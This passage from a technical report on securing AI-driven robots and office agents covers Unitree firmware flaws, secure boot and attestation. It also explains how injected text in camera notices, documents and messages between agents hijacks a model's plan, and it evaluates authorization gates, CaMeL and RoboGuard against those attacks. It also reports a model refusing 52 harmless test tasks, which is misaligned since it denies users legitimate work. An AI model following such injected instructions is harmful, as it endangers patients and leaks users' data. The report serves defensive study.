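| Sensors and control | The phone app accepts any server's certificate | Read or alter traffic to the cloud |
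| Sensors and control | Remote login has a weak default password | Take over the robot's operating system |
| Core components | The chatbot refuses requests in English but not in Chinese | Obtain insults and other unsafe replies |
| Core components | The phone app relays commands from other apps | Control the robot from a malicious app |
| Core components | The cloud service asks for little proof of ownership | Register someone else's robot |
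| Core components | The cloud service also protects cancellation poorly | Remove the real owner's registration |
| External interfaces | The USB port gives open access to the firmware | Copy or replace the robot's software |

Only the chatbot flaw concerns the model's own behaviour. Huang and colleagues argue that switching languages could also make a robot that takes spoken orders move unsafely, but their published example shows only offensive conversation. Remote login and the USB port are more serious because either lets an attacker replace the software that moves the legs.

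The paper's overview describes the fifth flaw as a fallback to an obsolete form of Wi-Fi encryption, but its detailed account describes the default password instead. Huang and colleagues also call all ten flaws previously undocumented, although other researchers had published the shared key and the fixed handshake in September.

### The Bluetooth flaw in the G1 and its relatives

The researchers, Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov, found a command injection flaw in the Wi-Fi setup of Unitree's robots. The robots receive the network's name and password over Bluetooth and insert them into a system command without checking them. A command hidden in either field can therefore run with full privileges.

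*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes the flaw in Unitree's G1 humanoid robot and reports that it also affects the H1 and R1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs. These robots share the flaw because, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), Unitree derived the firmware for all its models from the same code.

The flaw has four official entries.

| Entry | What it covers |
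|---|---|
| CVE-2025-35027 | Command injection through one of two Wi-Fi scripts |
| CVE-2025-60017 | Command injection through the other script |
| CVE-2025-60250 | The encryption key that all the robots share |
| CVE-2025-60251 | The fixed handshake text |

A hospital that asks whether its supplier has fixed "the Bluetooth flaw" should ask about each entry. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), by Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), the group that registered the first entry, explains that the two scripts need separate fixes. Replacing the shared key would keep strangers out, but a legitimate user could still gain full control of the operating system through the Wi-Fi setup, which shouldn't allow it.

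The official severity score is 7.3 out of 10, on the assumption that the attacker has already logged in. AHA! calls this assumption somewhat misleading because anyone with the shared key can get past the login. The standard formula gives 8.1 without a login requirement, and 8.8 if it also counts the attacker's ability to shut the robot down. It does not account for the risk of the robot walking into somebody.

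A compromised robot can also attack other robots that come within Bluetooth range. Sabouri reports that researchers at a 2025 security conference demonstrated this spread between Unitree robots. In a hospital with several of these robots, one left unattended near an entrance could endanger the rest.

#### Unitree's response and the state of the fixes

The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!'s timeline, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years, and the researchers published their findings on 20 September. Unitree then said on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix the flaw it had registered.

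Replacing a shared key could reasonably take a while, because the phone app and robots already in use have to change together. Rejecting commands hidden in a network name should be much quicker.

None of the public entries lists a version that fixes the flaw. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, was last changed in January 2026 and keeps the score of 7.3. Positive Technologies' undated entry, *PT-2025-39519 · Unitree · Unitree B2+3*, suggests turning off Bluetooth for now. Huang and colleagues don't report a fix for any of the ten flaws they describe either. Unitree may have fixed some of them without announcing it, so an owner should ask which version fixes each flaw and have someone test it.

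Automatic scanners could falsely reassure the owner. MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the record that many scanners rely on, lists the Go2 up to version 1.1.8 and the G1 up to version 1.4.4 as affected. It marks later versions as unaffected and omits the H1 and B2. A scanner could therefore pass a B2 that has the flaw, or a newer Go2 that nobody has checked.

### What the G1 sends to its maker

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that the G1 regularly sends data to outside servers without notifying its user. This would continue even if Unitree fixed the Bluetooth flaw, because the robot's normal software sends the data.

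On 9 September 2025, the team captured ten minutes of this traffic before it was encrypted. Every five minutes, the robot sent a report of about 4.6 kilobytes listing its battery state, its body position, the torque and temperature of each joint, and its active services. The researchers argue that sending this data without consent breaks European privacy law, but they don't cite a ruling by any regulator.

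It is less clear whether sound and pictures also leave the robot. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) writes in the summary of *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* that the transmissions include audio and visual data. In the shorter paper, he and his coauthors Makris and Finisterre acknowledge that their limited inspection couldn't confirm this, but they show that the robot's microphones and camera publish unencrypted data on the local network, where an eavesdropper could collect it.

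A report of 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes averages about 0.12 kilobits per second, but the team measured roughly 1.03 megabits per second to the main server, more than 8,000 times as much. The published numbers don't explain the difference. The measured rate would be enough for compressed sound or low-quality video, but the extra data could also be ordinary traffic that the capture missed, or a brief burst. A longer capture could show which explanation is right.

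A hospital could block both servers at its firewall. But the robot's update program connects to one of them, so the hospital might also lose security fixes.

Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security and developed the AI defence that the paper recommends. The paper calls the G1's security the most mature its authors have seen in a commercial robot. In a comparison with the rest of the industry, it says the G1 has no hard-coded secrets, although it also reports finding two keys that are identical in every unit.

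### The chain of protection

Huang and colleagues want makers to protect firmware with secure boot, authenticated installation, blocks on installing older versions, and restricted debug ports. These measures depend on one another. A signature check on updates does little if an attacker can write to the robot's storage through a USB cable.

#### A root key and secure boot

The maker first stores a public key, or its hash, in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite, along with a small program that uses it. The matching private key stays with the maker, so taking a robot apart doesn't reveal it. The secret key in Unitree's phone app, by contrast, let anyone who extracted it imitate the app.

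When the robot starts, the program in the chip checks the signature on the bootloader, the software that loads the operating system. The bootloader runs only if its signature is valid, and it then checks the core of the operating system in the same way. With secure boot, the Go2 would not have started a modified system written through its USB port.

Secure boot wouldn't have prevented the Bluetooth attack, because the vulnerable Wi-Fi program was Unitree's own and would have carried a valid signature. A restart might remove the intruder's changes to files the robot checks, but not changes hidden among the user's settings.

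The secure boot chain may also end too early. Feng and colleagues point out that a robot usually loads its model's weights after startup, so the weights need a separate check. The hospital robot's motor board has its own chip and firmware. If that chip doesn't check its firmware, secure boot on the main computer doesn't protect the wheels.

An attacker with the right equipment can sometimes make a chip skip the check. Feng and colleagues describe brief drops in voltage that disrupt a chip's calculations, and laser pulses that change what it reads from memory. Both require physical access and considerable skill. A root key also can't show that the chip itself is free of tampering, since someone could have altered its design or added a component before the robot reached the hospital.

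#### Signed updates and theft of the signing key

The robot should check an update's signature before installing it, wherever the file came from. An attacker who took over the download server or the hospital's Wi-Fi could then block an update but couldn't replace it. Sabouri cites the G1 research as evidence that someone with network access could manipulate that robot's updates. In the shorter G1 paper, this attack appears only among those an AI agent planned, and the team didn't carry it out.

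An attacker who steals the maker's private signing key can sign malicious firmware that every robot accepts. Secure boot will start it because the signature is valid. The attacker may still need a way to deliver the update, but a hijacked server or an open port would be enough.

Makers can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a dedicated security device and requiring several employees to approve each signature. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each of five employees who can approve signatures. If one approval is enough, the attacker has about a 10% chance of obtaining a signature. If three are required, the chance falls to about 0.008%. These figures assume that the five risks are independent, which is less true if the attacker sends one phishing email to the whole team.

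The maker also needs a way to replace a stolen key. If the chip permanently accepts only one root key, the maker may have to replace hardware in every robot. A better design writes the hashes of several root keys into the chip at the factory and lets the maker permanently disable a stolen one. The maker can also sign updates with a separate key and use the root key, kept offline, only to sign that update key, so that a theft from the update server doesn't expose the root key.

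An attacker who can change the source code doesn't need the signing key, because the maker will sign the result. Sabouri mentions the 2024 XZ Utils case, in which someone put a backdoor into a widely used software library through its normal release process. A hospital can limit the damage by trying each update on one robot first, in an empty corridor, though a backdoor that waits for a trigger would pass that test.

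#### Old versions with valid signatures

Even if Unitree releases a Go2 update that fixes all the Bluetooth flaws, version 1.1.8 will still have a valid signature. An attacker who can install firmware could then reinstall that version and exploit the flaws again.

To prevent this, the robot stores a minimum version number *c* in a counter that can only increase. It accepts firmware with security version *s* only if

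$$s \geq c$$

and raises *c* to *s* after the new version has worked properly. The counter has to be in protected hardware, since an intruder could reset a number stored in an ordinary file. Feng and colleagues report that laser attacks on small controllers have got past counters of this kind.

This protection can inconvenience honest owners. If an update makes the hospital robot steer badly, the hospital may want the previous version back. To allow this, the maker can wait a few weeks before raising the minimum version number, or reissue the old software with the security fix and a new number. Someone who steals the signing key could also release firmware with an enormous version number, which would make the robot refuse the maker's genuine updates.

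#### Attestation

With attestation, the robot proves to another computer which software it started. A protected part of the robot hashes each stage *s*ᵢ before it runs and combines the result with the previous ones:

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \parallel H(s_i))$$

Here *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins two values. The final value changes if anyone alters, adds or reorders a stage. The robot uses its own key to sign both this value and a random number from the hospital's server, which prevents an intruder from reusing an old report. The server compares the value with its approved list before giving the robot a package.

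Huang and colleagues note that a Go2's owner can't verify the state of its software because access to the firmware is open. Attestation would let the owner detect a replaced operating system. It may also catch malicious firmware signed with a stolen key, because the firmware's measured value won't be on the hospital's list. Catching such firmware requires the hospital to approve each release itself instead of automatically accepting anything with a valid signature.

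Feng and colleagues stress that verifying a robot's identity isn't enough, because a genuine robot can run tampered software. A report made at startup also can't reveal an attacker who breaks in over Bluetooth ten minutes later. The hospital could restart each robot every night and request a new report, but this would miss attacks during the day. Like secure boot, the report has to cover the motor board.

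#### Debug ports

Engineers use debug ports to test a circuit board and install its first software. If the ports stay open after the robot leaves the factory, someone with physical access may be able to read its memory, change its motor limits or bypass secure boot. Huang and colleagues copied all of the Go2's storage through its USB port without a password. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found exposed debug connectors inside the G1.

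A maker can disable these ports permanently or require a signed request, valid for one robot, to reopen them. Permanent closure makes repairs harder and obstructs the kind of research that uncovered these flaws. Signed requests avoid both problems if the maker grants them to owners and researchers, but anyone who steals the service key can open the ports too. Closed ports won't stop a skilled attacker from removing a memory chip and reading it directly, so the robot should also encrypt its secrets.

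#### A separate key for each robot

Unitree's robots shared a setup key, and strangers could use the copy in the phone app to exploit the Bluetooth flaw or read owners' Wi-Fi passwords. Giving each robot its own key would have prevented this. Registering someone else's robot with the cloud service took only a serial number. It would have been much harder if the service had also required proof that the robot held its own key.

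The keys must also be hard to guess. The G1 has a second layer of encryption for its settings, and it derives that layer's keys from a 32-bit number, which has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer that tried ten million values a second would try them all in about seven minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues worked out the algorithm but didn't finish reconstructing how the robot chooses the number.

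Some chips can derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences, so the maker doesn't have to store the key on the device. Some makers instead generate the keys at the factory, where a thief might copy the whole list. Giving each robot its own key also wouldn't stop an authorized user from exploiting command injection.

### How other robot dogs compare

Sabouri's survey describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as the security benchmark among robot dogs. Each Spot has its own keys, encrypts its communications, uses certificates to identify both sides of a connection, and protects its firmware with signed hash trees.

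To build a hash tree, the software's maker divides the software into small blocks and hashes each one. The maker then hashes the results in pairs, repeats this until a single value remains, and signs that value. To check one block out of a million, a robot needs about 20 other hashes instead of the whole file. This makes it practical to check software as the robot reads it, as well as at startup.

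On the Go2, these protections would address the shared key and the replaced firmware. However, the comparison between Spot and Unitree's robots is uneven because Sabouri's account of Spot relies on the manufacturer's documents, while independent researchers took Unitree's robots apart. Unitree's low prices and open design probably also attract more researchers, which would lead to more published flaws.

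Other makers' robots, including expensive ones, have such flaws too. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, which US and allied forces use, had passwords written into its phone app, and several of its physical ports required no login. Sabouri gives it and Unitree the same overall security score, 2.2 out of 10. ANYbotics, the Swiss maker of the ANYmal, has no published flaws but also no published independent audit, so a buyer can't tell whether its firmware is well protected.

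### Stops that don't depend on the firmware

The software protections can all fail, so a robot also needs a stop mechanism that its firmware can't override. The hospital robot's red button could open a switch in the motors' power line, cutting their power even if an attacker controlled the main computer and the motor board. If the button only sent a "stop" message to the motor board, altered firmware could ignore the message.

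Feng and colleagues recommend that stopping functions keep working when the main controller is compromised. They distinguish an emergency stop, which a person starts, from a protective stop, which a device such as a pressure-sensitive bumper triggers. They also warn that attackers can target a stop button that is wireless or relies on software.

An interlock is a device that prevents movement unless a condition holds. For example, a separate speed monitor could have its own wheel sensor and cut the motor power above 0.6 metres per second. The firmware attack described at the start would trip the monitor before the robot reached 2 metres per second. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, the robot would stop within about a quarter of a metre. The monitor shouldn't share a sensor with the motor board or accept updates through the main computer, or a single attack could defeat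 both the monitor and the board.

An interlock can enforce only simple physical limits. It can't detect that the robot is slowly carrying medicine to the wrong ward, and an attacker could keep the robot just below the speed limit. An attacker could also trip the interlock repeatedly to stop the robot from working, which is usually safer than letting the robot move but still delays the medicine.

Cutting the power isn't safe for every robot. A wheeled robot needs brakes that engage without electricity, or it may roll down a ramp. An arm that loses power could drop what it is holding unless its joints lock. Sabouri points out that a robot dog stopped mid-step may fall, especially on stairs. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules of energy, about the same as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres.

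Robot dogs may therefore need a controlled descent before the power goes off. Sabouri cites research that predicted falls with 95% accuracy about 0.4 seconds ahead, and found that robots hit the ground roughly three times as fast in uncontrolled falls as in controlled ones. But a controlled descent needs working software. One option is a small independent controller that lowers the robot, with a timer that cuts the power soon afterwards whatever the controller does.

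### What EU law requires of makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most products with software that can connect to a network or another device. It exempts medical devices, which have their own rules, but a robot that only carries packages is probably not a medical device.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A published demonstration doesn't trigger this duty by itself, so the Unitree disclosure might not have triggered it.

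The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, with secure default settings and protection against unauthorized changes to their software. They must also fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. A default password shared by every robot, or a fix that takes years, would be hard to defend under these rules. Robots placed on the market before that date are exempt from the main requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty still covers them.

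The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) deals with physical danger and applies from 20 January 2027. Makers must protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must identify the safety software installed on it and record evidence of changes to it. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

Neither law requires a particular form of secure boot or attestation. A hospital buying a robot before these dates can set its own requirements in the contract, including a demonstration that the emergency stop works when the main computer is off.

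## Authorizing actions outside the model

An interlock can stop the hospital robot from moving too fast, but not from going to the wrong ward at a normal speed. An authorization gate can block that trip, using ordinary code outside the model to permit or block each proposed action under a fixed policy. The gate still works after an attacker has misled the model, because it checks the proposed action without using the model's reasons for it.

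If *A* is the set of all actions the tools can perform, and Π is the smaller set that the policy permits, then

$$\max_{a \in \Pi} \text{harm}(a) \le \max_{a \in A} \text{harm}(a)$$

As long as every action passes through the gate, a misled model can do no worse than the policy permits. A company can make Π small without predicting how an attacker will word the next injection.

### Limits for the office assistant

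Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. To mail Dana the action items from Monday's minutes, the office assistant has to read one file and send one message. The employee's account can do much more, and any tool server that runs under it can do the same.

| Part | What it needs | What the company can take away |
|---|---|---|
| File server | Permission to read the folder of minutes | All other folders, permission to change files, the network |
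| Mail server | A token for sending mail, a connection to the mail provider | Permission to read or delete mail, the laptop's files, all other destinations |
| Minutes skill | Its instructions and perhaps a formatting script | Saved passwords, the network, permission to install programs |
| Host application | Connections to the model's provider and the tool servers | Direct access to the employee's files, all other destinations |

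Isolation enforces these limits. A file server's definition may mention only the folder of minutes, but its code can open any file that its account can. The company can run each server in a separate container and have the operating system give the file server access to only that folder. If an update then makes the file server malicious, it can't read the mail server's token or the employee's passwords.

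Limits on network destinations make stolen data harder to send out. A file server on the laptop needs no network connection, so the company can block its access. A malicious one could then read the minutes but couldn't upload them. The mail server needs to reach only the mail provider. Each permitted destination should be as narrow as possible. If the company permits a whole file-sharing service, an attacker with an account there can still receive the employee's files.

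None of this stops the model from mailing the minutes to a stranger, because the message goes through the permitted mail provider. The gate therefore has to check the call to `send_email`. It might apply this policy:

```text
permit if the employee chose the recipient for this task
       and the address matches the company directory
       and the message has no attachments
ask the employee if the recipient is another colleague
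block everything else
```

The employee could choose Dana from a list before the model starts, so the gate doesn't have to interpret her sentence. The gate then looks up Dana's address itself, so an altered contacts tool can't substitute a different address. A hostile line in the minutes could still make the model put a confidential paragraph in Dana's message, but it couldn't get that paragraph sent outside the company.

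The policy also blocks a message to a customer, which the employee may have a good reason to send. The company has to decide whether to extend the policy to allow such messages or have her send them by hand.

A gate on one tool does little if the agent can get the same result another way. An agent with a command line could upload the minutes without calling `send_email`, so the command line needs the same network limits. The gate usually can't block calls to tools that run on the model provider's servers, so the company can turn off any of these tools it wouldn't want to run unchecked.

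Robots often lack such a check. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, a hostile instruction could travel from the user interface to the motors without any independent check of what the plan meant.

### Safe actions and authorized actions

Suppose the hospital robot is carrying medicine that has to reach Station 101 by 14:30, and the nurse has approved delivery only to that station. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103, so the model changes the plan. The corridor is clear and the robot stays below its speed limit, so a physical safety check approves every movement even though the nurse did not approve delivery to Station 103.

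This example comes from *AuthGuard-R* by Saidattu Chepuri and Vikas Srivastava, who call the attack "safety-compliant mission hijacking". The notice might be genuine. The robot can report it and ask the nurse what to do.

*AuthGuard-R* treats safety and authorization as two separate predicates, or yes-or-no tests. Let *s* be the current state of the robot and its surroundings, *a* the proposed action, *t* the time and *M* the mission. The action is safe if

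$$\mathcal{S}(s, a) = 1$$

and authorized if

$$a \in \Pi_M(s, t)$$

where Π*ₘ*(*s*, *t*) is the set of actions that the mission permits in that state at that time. The robot acts only if both tests succeed. Driving to Station 101 through a group of patients would be authorized but unsafe, while driving down an empty corridor to Station 103 is safe but unauthorized.

#### The signed mission

A program called the mission compiler turns the nurse's request into a list of fields. It may use a language model to suggest them, but ordinary code checks the format, and the nurse has to confirm the result. If she asks the robot to bring a package "to the office", the compiler has to find out which package and which office. Once she signs the mission, the gate uses only the signed fields and ignores her original request.

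The table below compares an example mission with the plan the model makes after reading the notice.

| Field | Signed mission | New plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Robot 7 | Robot 7 | Accept |
| Action | Travel, carry or release | Travel | Accept |
| Object | Package P1 | Package P1 | Accept |
| Destination | Station 101 | Station 103 | Reject |
| Source of the destination | Nurse | Camera | Reject |
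| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:10 | Accept |

A single rejection blocks the action. If Station 101 really is closed, the nurse can sign a new version of the mission with Station 103 as the destination. The gate then accepts the new version and cancels the old one.

#### Source labels

Each piece of information has a label that records where it entered the system, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, a camera, a microphone, a retrieved document or the model. The label determines which fields the information may affect, but doesn't show whether the information is true.

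A trusted sensor may update the robot's position or report an obstacle. Text from a camera may describe the corridor, but it can't change the destination, the package or the permission to record video. The software assigns the labels itself because a misled model might label the notice as an order from the nurse.

These labels work even when all the sources are combined in one prompt. With this gate, forged laser readings like those in *RIPA* could still influence the model's plan, but they couldn't add a new destination to the mission.

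#### Expiry and robot identity

The mission expires at 14:30, and the gate keeps a record of finished and cancelled missions. An attacker who has copied the signed mission therefore can't use it to repeat the delivery. The record has to survive a crash. If the robot restores an old backup in which the delivery is still active, the gate will accept the mission again until it expires.

The mission also names one robot, because a small delivery robot and a powerful industrial arm may both accept the same command to move an object. The gate compares that name with an identity stored securely on the robot, because an attacker could change a name sent over the network.

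If the gate can't verify a mission, it rejects the action. A separate policy can still permit a few emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or calling for help. If the gate crashes, the motor controller must never fall back on the model's raw commands.

### How the gate performed

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorized actions that broke no physical safety rule. As intended, a safety check alone accepted all 11. The safety check and an authorization gate together rejected all 11 and accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test.

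They then tried to mislead two real models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Qwen2.5 7B. The attacks arrived as text from a camera, a transcript of speech or a printed note. Some used fixed wording, while in others a second copy of the same model rewrote the attack after each response.

| Model | Type of attack | Unauthorized proposals | Blocked by the gate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed wording | 11 of 60 | 11 |
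| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed wording | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 |

The models differed greatly in how well they resisted the attacks, but the gate blocked all 109 unauthorized proposals. With fixed wording, even the more resistant model, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the wrong object in all ten attempts to make it do so, although it ignored nearly all the other attacks.

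The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the gate repeated similar comparisons across ten runs in each of six categories. Code that compares "Station 103" with "Station 101" should reject the mismatch every time. The results mainly show that real models propose such actions and that the software can turn their proposals into a form the gate can check.

An early failure is more informative. The policy for one mission was supposed to let the robot return to base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the researchers had left out that condition, so the gate accepted an unwanted return. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. The final score presumably reflects the corrected policy.

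Seven legitimate actions are also too few to establish how many legitimate tasks the gate would keep from being completed. A gate that wrongly rejected a quarter of all legitimate actions would have about a 13% chance of accepting all seven.

Chepuri and Srivastava describe their results as preliminary. They haven't tested the gate in a full robot simulator or with ROS 2, where it would have to handle long deliveries, changes of plan and feedback from motors. They prove that an attacker who can't forge a signature or break the hash function can't get an unauthorized action past the gate. The proof assumes that the code checks the policy correctly, that the policy matches what the nurse meant, and that the robot's information about its own state is accurate. If the robot is at Station 103 but its location software reports Station 101, the gate may let it release the medicine at Station 103.

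### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but can't call tools. For the office assistant, the program might be

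```python
minutes = read_file("monday-minutes")
items = quarantined_model("List the action items", minutes)
send_email(recipient="Dana", body=items)
```

Ordinary software runs this program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check those records against a policy, such as a ban on sending private data to people who aren't authorized to read it.

The privileged model never reads the minutes, so a hostile line in them can't add a second call to `send_email`. The line can still change the list of action items, because the quarantined model reads the minutes. If the employee had asked the assistant to email whoever the minutes named, the line could also change the recipient, and only a data policy would block the message.

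CaMeL offers much less protection against tool poisoning. Under its guarantee, tool descriptions are trusted information that may shape the program, so a poisoned definition would reach the privileged model directly. The company still has to review and pin its tool definitions.

#### When one agent instructs another

Giving mail and calendar tools to separate agents keeps the tools' definitions apart, but the agents then have to communicate. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an attack can get through this communication even if CaMeL protects each agent.

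A system of three agents was asked to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The coordinating agent's privileged model never read this instruction, but the agent's program included a summary of the database's contents in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as an order from its user and added a step to email the data.

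The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They also prove that in any system where at least two agents can freely pass results to one another and a tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's program can use the values, but the agent's privileged model can't read them.

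#### Protection and cost

The team tested five models on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases, using the same model throughout each system. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when it protected each agent separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents used boundary laundering.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
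|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The completion rates for Claude Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks, because the model refused the other 52 even though they were harmless. The researchers suspect that it recognized the tasks as part of a security test.

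Multi-CaMeL gave the most protection to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it they completed only about a quarter of their tasks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding it reduced task completion by 21 percentage points with no measured gain in protection. CaMeL may still help GPT-5.5 against other attacks, since the test used a fixed set. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every leading model included.

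Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss in task performance modest for the strongest models, but this is true of only some results. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate from 87.5% to 79.5% and Claude Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the original CaMeL as having comparable task performance on a benchmark for single agents, so part of the loss may come from dividing the work among several agents.

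Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model has to write its program before any tool has returned a result. If the employee asks the assistant to do the tasks assigned to her in Monday's minutes, the model can't list the necessary steps in advance. An ordinary agent would read the minutes and then decide what to do, but this also lets a hostile line in the minutes take control of the agent.

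All these tests ran without data policies. They show that CaMeL can stop an attacker from adding actions, but not how well it stops one from changing a recipient or an amount in a planned action. Data policies would probably block some legitimate tasks too.

Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing steps run. For example, if the program mails Dana when the project is marked late in the minutes, an attacker could trigger that message by changing the minutes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, citing *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. They also acknowledge that CaMeL's software sometimes loses track of data that affects a value only through such a condition, and their own implementation has the same flaw.

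### Checking physical safety

RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), checks whether a robot's plan is physically safe. A language model writes specific rules based on general ones, a description of the robot and a map of its surroundings, and ordinary code enforces them. The model never receives the user's messages, so an attacker can't prompt it directly.

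In one demonstration, an attacker told a robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, the model wrote a rule against approaching them. The code then checked each new plan against that rule and replaced any plan that broke it.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto someone. They tried ten wordings of each in three simulated environments, or 210 trials per attack. With the most effective attack, the unprotected robot carried out 92.3% of the harmful plans. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When the attacker had full access to RoboGuard's internal state and could adapt to it, the rate was 5.2%.

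The robot completed all ten safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests and again allowed ten safe tasks. Each check used one extra language model call and about 4,300 tokens, which is reasonable for a plan but far too slow for every wheel command.

Ten safe tasks are better evidence than the seven legitimate actions in the *AuthGuard-R* test, but the ten were fairly easy, such as finding an object or inspecting a harmless area. A safety check is more likely to make mistakes near the limit of what is safe. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes RoboGuard in a benchmark that gives each scene a harmful goal and a similar harmless one. For example, a robot might be asked to hand over an object gently or with excessive force. A defence that rejects both goals gets no credit for usefulness.

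RoboGuard's failures came from the rules its model wrote. The code enforces whatever rules it receives, so it can't make up for a missing one. In some trials, the model had to recognize that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When the team stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one test rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. If someone has removed a trolley from the map, nothing would prompt the model to write a rule about it. Even with an accurate map, the notice about Station 103 could send medicine to the wrong nurse without breaking any of the three general rules the researchers gave RoboGuard, which cover privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. The hospital therefore needs an authorization gate as well as RoboGuard.

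### Asking a person

A gate can refer an action to a person when the policy doesn't determine whether to allow it. *AuthGuard-R* requires more approvals for riskier actions. One operator can authorize a trip along a public corridor, but entering a restricted area may also require a supervisor's approval. Disabling a safety interlock may require approval from several members of a larger group. Each approval applies to one action in one version of the mission, so permission to enter one locked room doesn't apply to other rooms.

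There are no measurements to compare with the results for CaMeL and RoboGuard. Chepuri and Srivastava tested whether an attacker could get past the required number of approvals, and their code blocked the attempt. They didn't test whether people make good decisions or measure how many tasks fail because nobody answers. They expect people's response times to cause more delay than the cryptography.

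The number of approval requests probably matters a great deal. Suppose the office assistant makes 40 tool calls a day, and one call a month is malicious. If the gate requires approval for every call, the employee has to find one bad request among about 800. At 15 seconds each, the requests take ten minutes a day, and she may soon start approving them without reading. If ordinary code handles the routine calls and the gate requires approval for only two a day, she has time to read both.

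The person approving an action also has to see exactly what the agent will do. In Invariant Labs' demonstration with Cursor, the confirmation window left out the login key that the agent was about to send. The approval gate should display the exact recipient, message and attachments instead of the model's summary of them. It should then run only the approved call, and ask again if anything changes.

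A person can use information that the gate doesn't have. The nurse can call Station 101 to ask whether it is closed. But if she is busy and the notice looks official, she may approve the change without calling. Human approval is therefore most useful for a small number of unusual or irreversible actions that the person can check.

### What a gate cannot stop

A gate enforces the policy it has, even if that policy is too broad. If the nurse signs a mission that permits delivery to any station on the ward, the gate will accept Station 103. Broad policies are tempting because they cause fewer interruptions. The hospital can look for overly broad policies by listing the actions each mission permits and checking whether the delivery needs each one. A malicious operator with a valid key can also sign a harmful mission, and the gate will enforce it.

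A permitted tool may do something different from what its call describes. The fake Postmark server would have passed the gate's check every time, because the calls it received were correct. Isolation limits what such a server can reach, but the server must still receive the message to send it.

An attacker can also bypass the gate by sending speed commands directly to the wheels or altering the motor firmware. A gate on the ward's server also leaves the wireless link to the robot exposed. Putting the gate on the robot and giving it the only key that the motor controller accepts closes some of these routes, but the firmware still has to be genuine.

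The gate also cannot keep the delivery on time if someone keeps posting false notices and the model keeps proposing forbidden plans.

Finally, an attacker who controls the gate can approve anything. The guarantees of *AuthGuard-R* also depend on the mission compiler, the stored keys, the clock, the record of finished missions and the software that estimates the robot's position. A small gate is easier to review, and the core of the prototype has only about 1,800 lines of code. The gate should run under a separate account, and its code and policy need to be protected from the agent in the same way as the list of approved hashes.

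## Testing the defences and recovering from a compromise

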